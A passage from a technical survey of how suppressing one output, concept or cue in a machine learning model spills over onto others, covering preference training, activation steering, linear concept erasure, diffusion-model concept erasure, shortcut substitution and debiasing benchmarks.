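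Displacement may be less harmful in other settings. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is mostly benign. *AlphaPO* (2025) argues that a controlled amount is useful because it makes outputs more varied, although too much is harmful. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a replacement loss designed to resist it.

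### Penalising a model's own answers

Training is on-policy when the model generates the answers it learns from. Squeezing should then be weaker, because a model mostly generates answers to which it already assigns high probability. In the four-output example, penalising A would raise the probability of every alternative, B to 0.43, C to 0.19 and D to 0.06. But the refusal experiment used answers the models had generated, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement between similar answers.

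Researchers have since looked for the effect in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new answers throughout training. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to a question, then reinforces those that score above the group's average and penalises those below it. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to one maths question at a time, restoring the original model after each. For some questions, the correct answers barely gained probability or lost it. When the penalties were removed, the correct answers to most of these questions gained much more probability.

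The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were almost right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format. Penalising every token of such an answer also penalises reasoning it shares with correct answers. Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty on those shared tokens. Removing all penalties lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with leaving them unchanged. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, and reports that the effect is stronger when the model assigns a low probability to wrong answers or when those answers resemble correct ones.

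Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that penalties could preserve variety. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by penalising its wrong answers without rewarding correct ones. On the MATH benchmark, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.9% of the problems at least once, the same as before training. A model rewarded only for correct answers reached 74.1% with one attempt but only 91.2% with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

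Their loss penalises p_y instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every score change by p_y. The score of another output j therefore rises by ηp_yp_j, and penalising an unlikely output has little effect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same expression but draws the opposite conclusion, that penalties shift probability towards outputs that are already likely and cause a collapse in variety. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) also proves that the likeliest alternative receives the largest increase. The formula alone doesn't determine whether variety collapses, because that depends on which outputs the training penalises and how often. Zhu and colleagues measured variety and found that it stayed close to the original model's level throughout training. Their result is good evidence for maths problems with a clear right answer, where the penalties stop once the model stops making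 the mistake.

Ren and Sutherland, Razin, Deng and Zhu all experimented on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Squeezing follows from softmax at any model size, but these experiments do not show how often it causes noticeable changes in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### What the likeliest alternative has in common with the target

Squeezing matters for correlated attributes because the likeliest alternative to an output usually fits the same context, so it often has the same topic or style. Suppose that in the four-output example, B is an insult and A is a friendly joke, both in slang, while C and D are formal replies. Slang then starts with a share of 80%. If B were cut by the same amount and the lost probability were shared proportionally, slang would fall to 75%, because it is more common in insults than in the other replies. The actual training step raises it to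 81% because A gains so much. The excess spillover is therefore large enough to turn joint suppression into a slight amplification of slang.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether likely alternatives resemble the target. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular facts, using a benchmark of private information about authors. They sampled alternative answers from the original model and sorted them into groups by probability. A language model judge rated the most likely group closest in meaning to the answers to be forgotten. Two common unlearning methods made this group more likely at first.

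One of these methods, negative preference optimization, penalises an answer less as it becomes less likely, and the likely paraphrases kept their probability throughout training. For example, the original model answered that one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The other method, gradient ascent, keeps applying the penalty and eventually ruined the model, which answered one question by repeating the word "always". *ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence. The second most likely token first replaces the suppressed one, and continued training then spreads the probability over random tokens.

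These experiments support only the first step of the argument, that probability moves to outputs with a similar meaning, because a paraphrase that still reveals the secret is part of what training was meant to suppress rather than spillover. The evidence on style is less direct. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on various kinds of answers, training on one ChatGPT-written answer strongly affected the probability of others, even if their meanings differed, perhaps because ChatGPT often reuses the same phrases.

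As a remedy, Li and colleagues penalise the model's own most likely answers along with the target. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, compared with 0.58 for negative preference optimization and 0.64 for a model retrained without the private information. This approach makes sense when the likely alternatives are paraphrases of a secret. If they are harmless replies in the same style, as in the slang example, penalising them could suppress them along with the target instead of amplifying them.

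## How shared internal representations carry an edit to other concepts

An edit to a network's activations can change concepts other than the target, because each activation vector represents many concepts at once.

### Concepts as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as an approximate sum:

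h ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + …

Here h is the activation vector for an input, each w is the direction of one concept, and each ρ is the degree to which the input has that concept.

Let v be the direction of the target concept and u the direction of an attribute, both with length 1. The dot products h·v and h·u then serve as readings of how strongly each is present. If an engineer subtracts α times the component of h along v, the new vector is:

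h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Taking the dot product with u gives the attribute's new reading:

h′·u = h·u − α(h·v)(u·v)

The reading therefore changes by −α(h·v)(u·v), where α is the suppression strength. The last factor, u·v, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions and measures their entanglement. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows an input that starts with a target reading of 4 and an attribute reading of 3.

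| Strength α | Target reading | Attribute reading, cosine 0.6 | Attribute reading, cosine −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.6 | 6.6 |

At α = 1, the target's reading is zero. The attribute's reading also falls if its overlap with the target is positive (joint suppression), and rises if the overlap is negative (amplification). Raising α to 1.5 makes either change larger, even though α = 1 already removes the target.

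These signs assume that h·v is positive. If it is zero, the subtraction does nothing, and if it is negative, the attribute moves the other way. Steering instead usually subtracts the same vector cv on every input. The attribute then changes by −c(u·v) even when the target is absent, so harmless prompts are affected too. The same arithmetic applies if v stands for gender, as in some debiasing methods, or for refusal, which may overlap with a model's persona.

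### Why directions overlap

A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that represent these concepts then cannot all be perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues studied this with small networks that compressed a list of the words in a passage into a short vector and then reconstructed the list. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the direction for "Christmas" lined up with the direction for "December", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. Related words clustered most clearly when the vectors were very short or when training penalised large weights.

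In experiments with artificial data, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that features that rarely occur together tend to take opposite directions. If large models do the same, and also give similar directions to features that often occur together, subtracting a target should lower the attributes that usually accompany it and raise those that rarely do, just as deleting the target from the training data would. However, correlated features often took perpendicular directions in the same experiments, so a correlation in the data does not guarantee that the directions in the network overlap.

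### How well the cosine predicts behaviour

The formula is exact at the layer the engineer edits, but later layers transform the result before the model produces any text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate the formula's predictions remain after those layers. They steered each of three language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, towards about 50 behaviours. A judge model then scored the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

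Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so general disruption doesn't explain the effects. The scores moved roughly in proportion to the steering strength, as the formula implies. But the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

The cosine between two concept vectors is the same in either order, so it predicts that steering towards either concept will affect the other in the same direction. But steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. So although the sign of the cosine determines what happens to a reading at one layer, it is weak evidence about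 what the model will write. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how later layers transform the edit. Their method correctly predicted the direction of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

### Estimating the target's direction

Engineers have to estimate the direction v, often by training a linear classifier to detect the concept and using its weights. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a classifier can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features identify it perfectly. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the gap between examples with and without the concept, which a correlated feature can widen.

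This creates an overlap that the model itself may not have. Suppose v and u are perpendicular, but the classifier learns the direction 0.8v + 0.6u. An input with a target reading of 4 and an attribute reading of 0 has a component of 3.2 along the learned direction. Subtracting that component leaves a target reading of 1.44 and an attribute reading of −1.92. The edit removes only part of the target and makes the attribute reading depend on it.

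Kumar and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method that repeatedly trains a classifier to detect a concept and removes the direction it uses from the model's representation. They applied INLP to text classifiers that did not use the concept, so correct removal would not have affected them. One of these judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. INLP reduced this classifier to guessing at every nonzero level of correlation they tested between negation words and contradiction, but not when there was no correlation.

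In synthetic data, the damage came sooner when the correlation was stronger, and stopping early did not solve the problem. In one case, the concept and the correct answer matched in 80% of the examples. At the point where the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before the edit, so partial removal had made the classifier more dependent on the concept it was supposed to ignore.

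### The smallest linear edit

Least-squares concept erasure, introduced by Belrose and colleagues (2023) in *LEACE*, doesn't require training a classifier. It is designed to edit activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess. They proved that this happens exactly when the average activation vector is the same for examples with and without the concept. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations the least, measured by average squared distance.

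The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that separates the groups, then reverses the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula simplifies to:

r(x) = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here x is an activation vector, μ is the average activation vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The vector δ is the average activation vector for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it. The score s(x) estimates how strongly x shows the concept, compared with the average example.

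Even this edit affects correlated attributes, because making the two groups' average vectors equal also makes their averages equal on every linear reading. In the café example from the first section, suppose one reading is 1 for a leather jacket and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for a smoker and 0 otherwise. The jacket reading averages 0.60 for smokers and 0.225 for non-smokers. LEACE brings both averages to 0.30 by subtracting 0.30 from every smoker's reading and adding 0.075 to every non-smoker's. The reading is now 0.70 for a smoker in a jacket and 1.075 for a non-smoker in a jacket, so it is a less reliable sign of a jacket.

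He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear erasure cannot avoid this kind of distortion. If an attribute is correlated with the erased concept, any linear reading that still detects the attribute must treat examples differently depending on whether the concept is present. They tested the effect on chest X-rays by erasing the presence of a chest tube, a treatment for a collapsed lung. The lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

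AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information therefore remained, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use. How much the edit affects an attribute depends on how the rest of the model extracts it.

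When two concepts are less correlated, erasing one can do little damage to the other. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies, and a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that does not adjust for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which means that much of its damage came from changing other features more than the erasure required.

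*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE by preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen attribute. In He and colleagues' X-ray data, however, linear classifiers retrained after this method scored within 0.009 of those retrained after ordinary LEACE.

### A bound for overlapping regions

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can thoroughly erase an entangled concept without disturbing others. For each prompt, they record the average output of one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through generation. They represent each concept as a region rather than a direction, and the region contains the vectors from all the prompts whose images show that concept. They then widen every region by a fixed radius and define the entanglement coefficient κ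 as the fraction of the target concept's region that overlaps another concept's region.

The argument uses two more quantities. The highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target is ε. The limit on how far the edit moves the vectors for other concepts, on average, is γ. There are also two stated assumptions:

- If a vector moves by a distance d, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most L × d, for some constant L.
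- Erasing the target moves every vector in its region by at least some minimum distance.

Take a prompt that always produced a horse. After erasure, it may do so with probability ε at most, so the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By the first assumption, its vector has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If a fraction κ of the vectors for other concepts lies in the shared part of the region and moves just as far, then:

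γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

More overlap or more thorough erasure therefore forces a larger disturbance. If L is 0.174, as Wang and colleagues estimate, and ε is 0.05, the minimum average movement is 4.4 for horses (κ = 0.81) and 1.5 for castles (κ = 0.27).

Nobody can compute the volume of such regions directly, so the team estimates κ from samples. For each target, it runs 50 prompts and compares the resulting vectors with those of related concepts. The estimate is the share of the target's vectors that lie close to at least one vector from a related concept. Two vectors count as close if they are within the typical distance between two of the target's own vectors. When the target was horses, comparing with mares alone gave an estimate of 0.78. Adding ponies raised it to 0.81, and adding five more related concepts did not raise it further.

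The estimate depends on the generation step at which it is measured. For castles, it was 0.77 at step 10 of 50, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. The ranking of concepts was more stable, and Wang and colleagues rely on that instead of the absolute values.

### Thirteen erasure methods

The team compared thirteen methods on five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They used an image classifier to check whether prompts that named the target still produced it, and whether prompts that named a neighbour, such as ponies when the target was horses, still produced the neighbour. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's success rate on the neighbour prompts as a percentage of the original model's.

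| Method | How it acts | Named target removed | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Direct weight edit | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4% | 64.7% |
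| SAeUron (no castles) | During generation | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| SLD | During generation | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 58.4% |
| RECE | Direct weight edit | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 99.8% | 18.0% |

No method both removed more than 90% of the named targets and kept more than 80% of the neighbours. STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the target back and then suppresses those too, removed almost everything (99.8% in the summary, although the results for individual targets average 98.5%) but damaged the neighbours most. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's representation, kept most neighbours but often failed when a prompt only hinted at the target. With prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack", the target still appeared in 24.5% of SEOT's pictures, compared with 3.5% for STEREO and 58.7% for the original model.

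CPE removed nearly as many targets as STEREO and kept four times as many neighbours, so much of STEREO's damage was avoidable. Most methods damaged neighbours far more than unrelated concepts. AdvUnlearn, for instance, preserved 99.4% of its success on unrelated prompts but only 71.5% on neighbours, so a general loss of quality cannot explain the damage to neighbours. STEREO preserved only 70.8% on unrelated prompts, so some of its damage was general.

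The bound also implies that damage should grow with κ. STEREO fits this prediction, but ESD does not.

| Target | κ | Neighbour preservation, STEREO | Neighbour preservation, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96% | 83.03% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60% | 87.35% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71% | 81.12% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75% | 58.02% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81% | 93.51% |

ESD's results are harder to interpret because it erased some targets more thoroughly than others (94.5% of bears but only 75% of dogs), and weaker erasure causes less damage. Wang and colleagues then tried four methods on five more targets. Average neighbour preservation fell from 65.0% for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (κ = 0.83), a small change for such a large difference in κ. Across all the targets, the only combinations of method and target that passed both the 90% and 80% thresholds involved castles and snakes, the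 two least entangled targets.

The evidence from newer image generators is thinner. On SDXL, the team tested only ESD, and neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, from 90.9% for cats (κ = 0.65) to 85.0% for castles (0.72) and 77.1% for dogs (0.92). Castles were much more entangled there than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so κ depends on the model as well as the concept. On FLUX, ESD preserved only 35.6–40.5% of neighbours but more than 95% of unrelated concepts. FLUX has no equivalent layer to measure, and a substitute estimate of κ was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots. ESD therefore damages neighbours on FLUX too, but the relation of that damage to κ is untested.

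### Gaps in the argument

The bound fails if a method can suppress the target without moving the activations at the measured layer. For example, a filter that blocks every finished picture of a horse reaches ε = 0 with no movement, which violates the first assumption. Edits to later layers could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption only by changing prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares a model before and after an edit. SEOT barely changed the activations at the layer where they measured movement across targets, yet it removed 82.6% of the named targets.

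The overlap is also a problem. By the first assumption, a prompt that always produces a horse and one that never does must have vectors at least 1/L apart, or about 5.7 with the estimated L. A prompt for a donkey alone can therefore fall inside the horse region only because the team widened it. Erasing horses must move the vectors that used to produce horses, but the first assumption doesn't require a nearby donkey vector to move too. The proof uses continuity to extend the minimum movement to the widened region, but continuity guarantees similar movement only for vectors that are close enough together.

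The proof needs a third assumption, stated in the paper's appendix, that at least a fraction κ of the vectors for other concepts lie in the overlap. But κ is the fraction of the target's region in the overlap, and the two fractions can be very different. If a model represents 1,000 other concepts and horses overlap with seven of them, those seven supply at most 0.7% of the other concepts' vectors, even though κ for horses is 0.81. The bound is more plausible for close neighbours, which are what the experiments measured.

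In one numerical check of the bound, Wang and colleagues divided κ(1 − ε) by the distance STEREO moved the neighbours' vectors and got nearly the same L for all five targets, within 7.8%. However, they measured κ at one layer and the distances at another. With κ taken from the same layer as the distances, L varies more than threefold, from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles, so the close agreement is weak support for the formula. The trade-off in the thirteen-method comparison does not depend on the formula, but that comparison covers only existing methods and cannot rule out a better one.

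Even if the bound holds, it gives no reason to expect amplification rather than joint suppression, because γ is a distance and has no sign. A vector that moves by 5 units can change an attribute's reading by anything from −5 to +5, depending on the direction it moves. The neighbour scores measure only losses, since they fall when a prompt for a donkey no longer produces a recognisable donkey, whatever the model draws instead.

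## How a model falls back on substitutes when one cue or bias is removed

Spillover can also arise from learning. If developers remove one cue and then train the model further, it may rely more on another cue that carries some of the same information.

### The dropped-feature formula

Linear regression gives the simplest example. Suppose an outcome y depends on two features:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

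Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. When x₂ is one unit higher, x₁ is therefore ρ units higher on average. If an analyst drops x₁ and fits the regression again, x₂ partly stands in for it, and its weight changes from β₂ to:

β₂ + ρβ₁

With β₁ = 0.8, β₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the weight triples from 0.2 to 0.6. This is the clearest case of true amplification, because the outcome depends on x₂ as much as before, but the predictions respond to it three times as strongly. The direction of the change depends on the correlation, so the weight would become −0.2 with ρ = −0.5 and stay at 0.2 with ρ = 0.

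The substitute recovers only part of what the model lost. If the noise has a variance of 0.16, the two features together explain 84% of the variation in y, but x₂ alone explains only 36%. The amplification occurs only if the model is refitted. If an analyst sets the first weight to zero without refitting, the second stays at 0.2.

Substitution does the most harm when the remaining feature is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses this term when a model bases its decisions on a feature that correlates with the answer but is irrelevant to the intended task. For example, some models that diagnose pneumonia depend on hospital identifiers in the images.

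*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit such data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. In one example, a relevant feature and two spurious ones all equal 1, and the outcome is 2. The three weights must add up to 2, so each is 2/3. Removing one spurious feature raises the other two weights to 1, so the model relies 50% more on both the remaining spurious feature and the relevant one.

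This can also happen in neural networks. When Khani and Liang stopped a classifier of celebrity photographs from using hair colour as a cue, it became less robust to whether the person wore earrings.

### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training pictures, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the object. For example, an urban car might stand in an alley next to a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road next to a cow. The two cues vary independently within each car type, so both are misleading in only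 0.25% of the training pictures.

A network with standard training classified 97.6% of pictures correctly when the cues were as reliable as in training. Each model has its own baseline, measured the same way, and the table shows how far accuracy fell below it when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
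| Standard | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| DI, background labels | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DI, object labels | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DI, labels for both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

CutMix pastes parts of training pictures into each other without targeting any particular cue. DI and SUBG use labels that identify the cue in each picture. DI trains a separate classifier for each value of the cue, and SUBG discards pictures until the cue no longer predicts the type of car. With labels for only one cue, both methods nearly eliminated the errors that cue had caused, but errors from the other cue grew by a factor of up to 3.9. With labels for both, DI removed almost all of the drop, although its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 89.0%.

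Some methods try to infer the labels from a partly trained network, so the result depends on how long that network has trained. The network learned the background first. With a network trained for one epoch, EIIL, one of these methods, reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop to 24.7. With two epochs, the pattern reversed, and the drops were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

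Li and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before.

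That is weak evidence of amplification, because with ImageNet's 50 test pictures per class, six points is only three pictures. Across all classes, the loss from the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The effects in UrbanCars are much larger.

### Lost support and greater reliance

The UrbanCars figures measure accuracy, which can fall even if the model doesn't rely more heavily on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how, using a simplified linear classifier. Each feature contributes evidence for or against the correct class, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. In the logistic version, a cue that matches the class with probability q contributes:

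s = log[q / (1 − q)]

The contribution is positive when the cue is right and negative when it is misleading. Alavi calls a cue "covered" if training includes edited pictures that randomise it, which reduces its weight to zero. In the table's invented example, the car contributes 2 and each of the two cues contributes 3.

| Picture | No cue covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
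| Both cues right | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Background misleading | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Object misleading | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both misleading | −4 | −1 | 2 |

Covering the background makes the classifier wrong when only the object is misleading. The object's weight is still 3, but the correct background no longer offsets it. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. The classifier goes from right to wrong on a group of pictures exactly when the group's total was positive but no larger than the contribution of the newly covered cue. The lowest total in each column still rises, from −4 to −1 to 2, so accuracy on the worst group never decreases in this model. Not every cue has to be covered if the relevant feature outweighs all the uncovered cues combined.

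This is consistent with the dropped-feature formula because the two concern different models. Suppose a classifier uses only the two UrbanCars cues, each coded as +1 or −1. A linear regression on both gives each a weight of about 0.50, and dropping one raises the other to 0.90. Logistic regression gives each a weight of log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, with or without the other. Its weights stay the same because it adds up the evidence from each cue, and the cues are independent once the type of car is known. If alleys and fire hydrants also tended to occur together among cars of the same type, dropping one could change the other's weight in logistic regression too.

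The results for DI and SUBG fit the lost-support explanation. If the background no longer matters, a misleading object should cause the same loss whatever the background. With background labels, SUBG lost 36.4 points when only the object was misleading and 35.8 when both cues were. DI lost 27.0 and 25.2 points, respectively. All these losses fall between the original losses of 11.2 and 69.2 points, so greater reliance on the object is not needed to explain them.

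CutMix does not fit, because it increased the loss from 69.2 to 86.5 points when both cues were misleading and so neither supported the right answer. This suggests that the network did rely more on the background relative to the car.

### Tests of the theory

Alavi tested the theory on pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues (a patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating), covering every combination of cues in turn. Of 512 comparisons between groups, 72.5% showed a significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points where the newly covered cue had pointed to the right answer and a cue still uncovered pointed to the wrong one. On the worst group, accuracy rose from 0% with no cues covered to 70.9% with all four covered.

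One prediction failed. Covering more cues should not affect a group whose misleading cues are all already covered, but such groups lost 8.5 points. The added cues had apparently helped the network with animals it could not recognise.

The effects were smaller in bird photographs that had a background cue and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Covering both raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

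In practice, a generative model may produce the edited pictures, and a second model, the validator, checks that the object is intact. If the validator accepts a picture in which a waterbird has become a landbird but kept its label, training teaches the classifier to ignore the bird. Alavi derives the highest rate of such errors at which every group remains correct:

δ* = [p − σ(R)] / (2p − 1)

Here p is the probability that the relevant feature indicates the right class, R is the sum of the uncovered cues' contributions, and σ is the sigmoid function from the DPO loss, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If p is close to 1 and one uncovered cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 10%. The limit is 50% if there are no uncovered cues.

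The limits for the bird photographs were lower because one class made up only 21% of the data. After correcting for this, Alavi calculated limits of 3% with only the background covered and 21% with both cues covered. With only the background covered, an error rate of 5% reduced accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The theory assumes that training uses only edited pictures. When half of the pictures in a simulation were unedited, covered cues kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. The quality of the edits also matters. On UrbanCars, exact edits raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits by a generative model reached an average of 72.0%. On celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits, slightly below the 44.8% from standard training.

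### A penalty on long answers

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting a reward model that favours long answers can redirect a language model's training towards other features the reward model favours. A typical correction subtracts length's contribution from the reward without refitting the rest, so the dropped-feature formula does not apply to the reward model itself. Any substitution must come from the language model trained on the corrected reward.

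Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens of an answer. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

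However, short answers may sound more confident simply because they leave out qualifications, so this doesn't establish that the model learned to use confidence as a substitute for length. Suppose length and confidence follow a normal distribution in the original model's answers, with a correlation of −0.4. A penalty that lowers average length by one standard deviation would then raise average confidence by 0.4 standard deviations, even if confidence had no effect on the reward. Comparing answers of equal length before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

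### Stereotypes in StereoSet

Social bias offers more potential substitutes because a model can hold stereotypes about many groups. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used each technique to target gender, profession, race and religion separately, which gave 160 interventions. After each one, they measured all four kinds of bias, which gave 640 evaluations.

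They used StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs an opening sentence with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation is that he doesn't speak English. The anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. The benchmark has three scores:

- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of items for which the model gives a higher probability to at least one of the two meaningful continuations than to the unrelated one.
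- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference.
- The combined score (ICAT) is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50, with a maximum of 100.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the interventions. The score for other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations. The first percentage covers only the targeted bias, so these results don't show that scores for other biases worsened more often than they improved.

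The combined score also mixes bias with coherence. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers these to 70 and 55, the combined score falls to 63, even though the model has become less biased. Some of the reported harm probably reflects lost coherence rather than increased bias, since LMS fell on average in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

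The average changes also suggest general damage. The combined score for profession fell by 3.16 points after interventions against professional stereotypes and by 3.20 after interventions against racial stereotypes. If the harm came from replacing one stereotype with another, we would not expect the profession score to fall as much when profession was the target.

Many interventions did not remove the bias they targeted, so there was nothing to replace. The stereotype score for the target fell in only about half of the runs:

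| Technique | Runs in which the target's stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit, which changes the weights of one layer | 72.5% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Subtracting a bias direction at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Subtracting it at one layer | 35.0% |

Religion showed both the largest harmful and the largest beneficial spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion in close connection with other social categories, but they also point to the small number of test items. The test used only 78 StereoSet items on religion, compared with 976 on race. If the model's preference changes on five items, the stereotype score moves by 6.4 points for religion and 0.5 for race. The three most beneficial spillovers all came from BiasEdit, but in one of them LMS fell by more than 20%.

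*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found a more consistent benefit. It debiased small models such as BERT for gender and race only, then tested them on CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark on which 50 is ideal. BERT's overall score improved from 60.48 to 51.86, and its scores for bias related to nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance also improved.

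### Gender training and physical appearance

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The training pairs came from gender questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no relevant information, so the correct answer is "not answerable". The other version mentions the teachers' experience and reviews, so the correct answer is one of the teachers.

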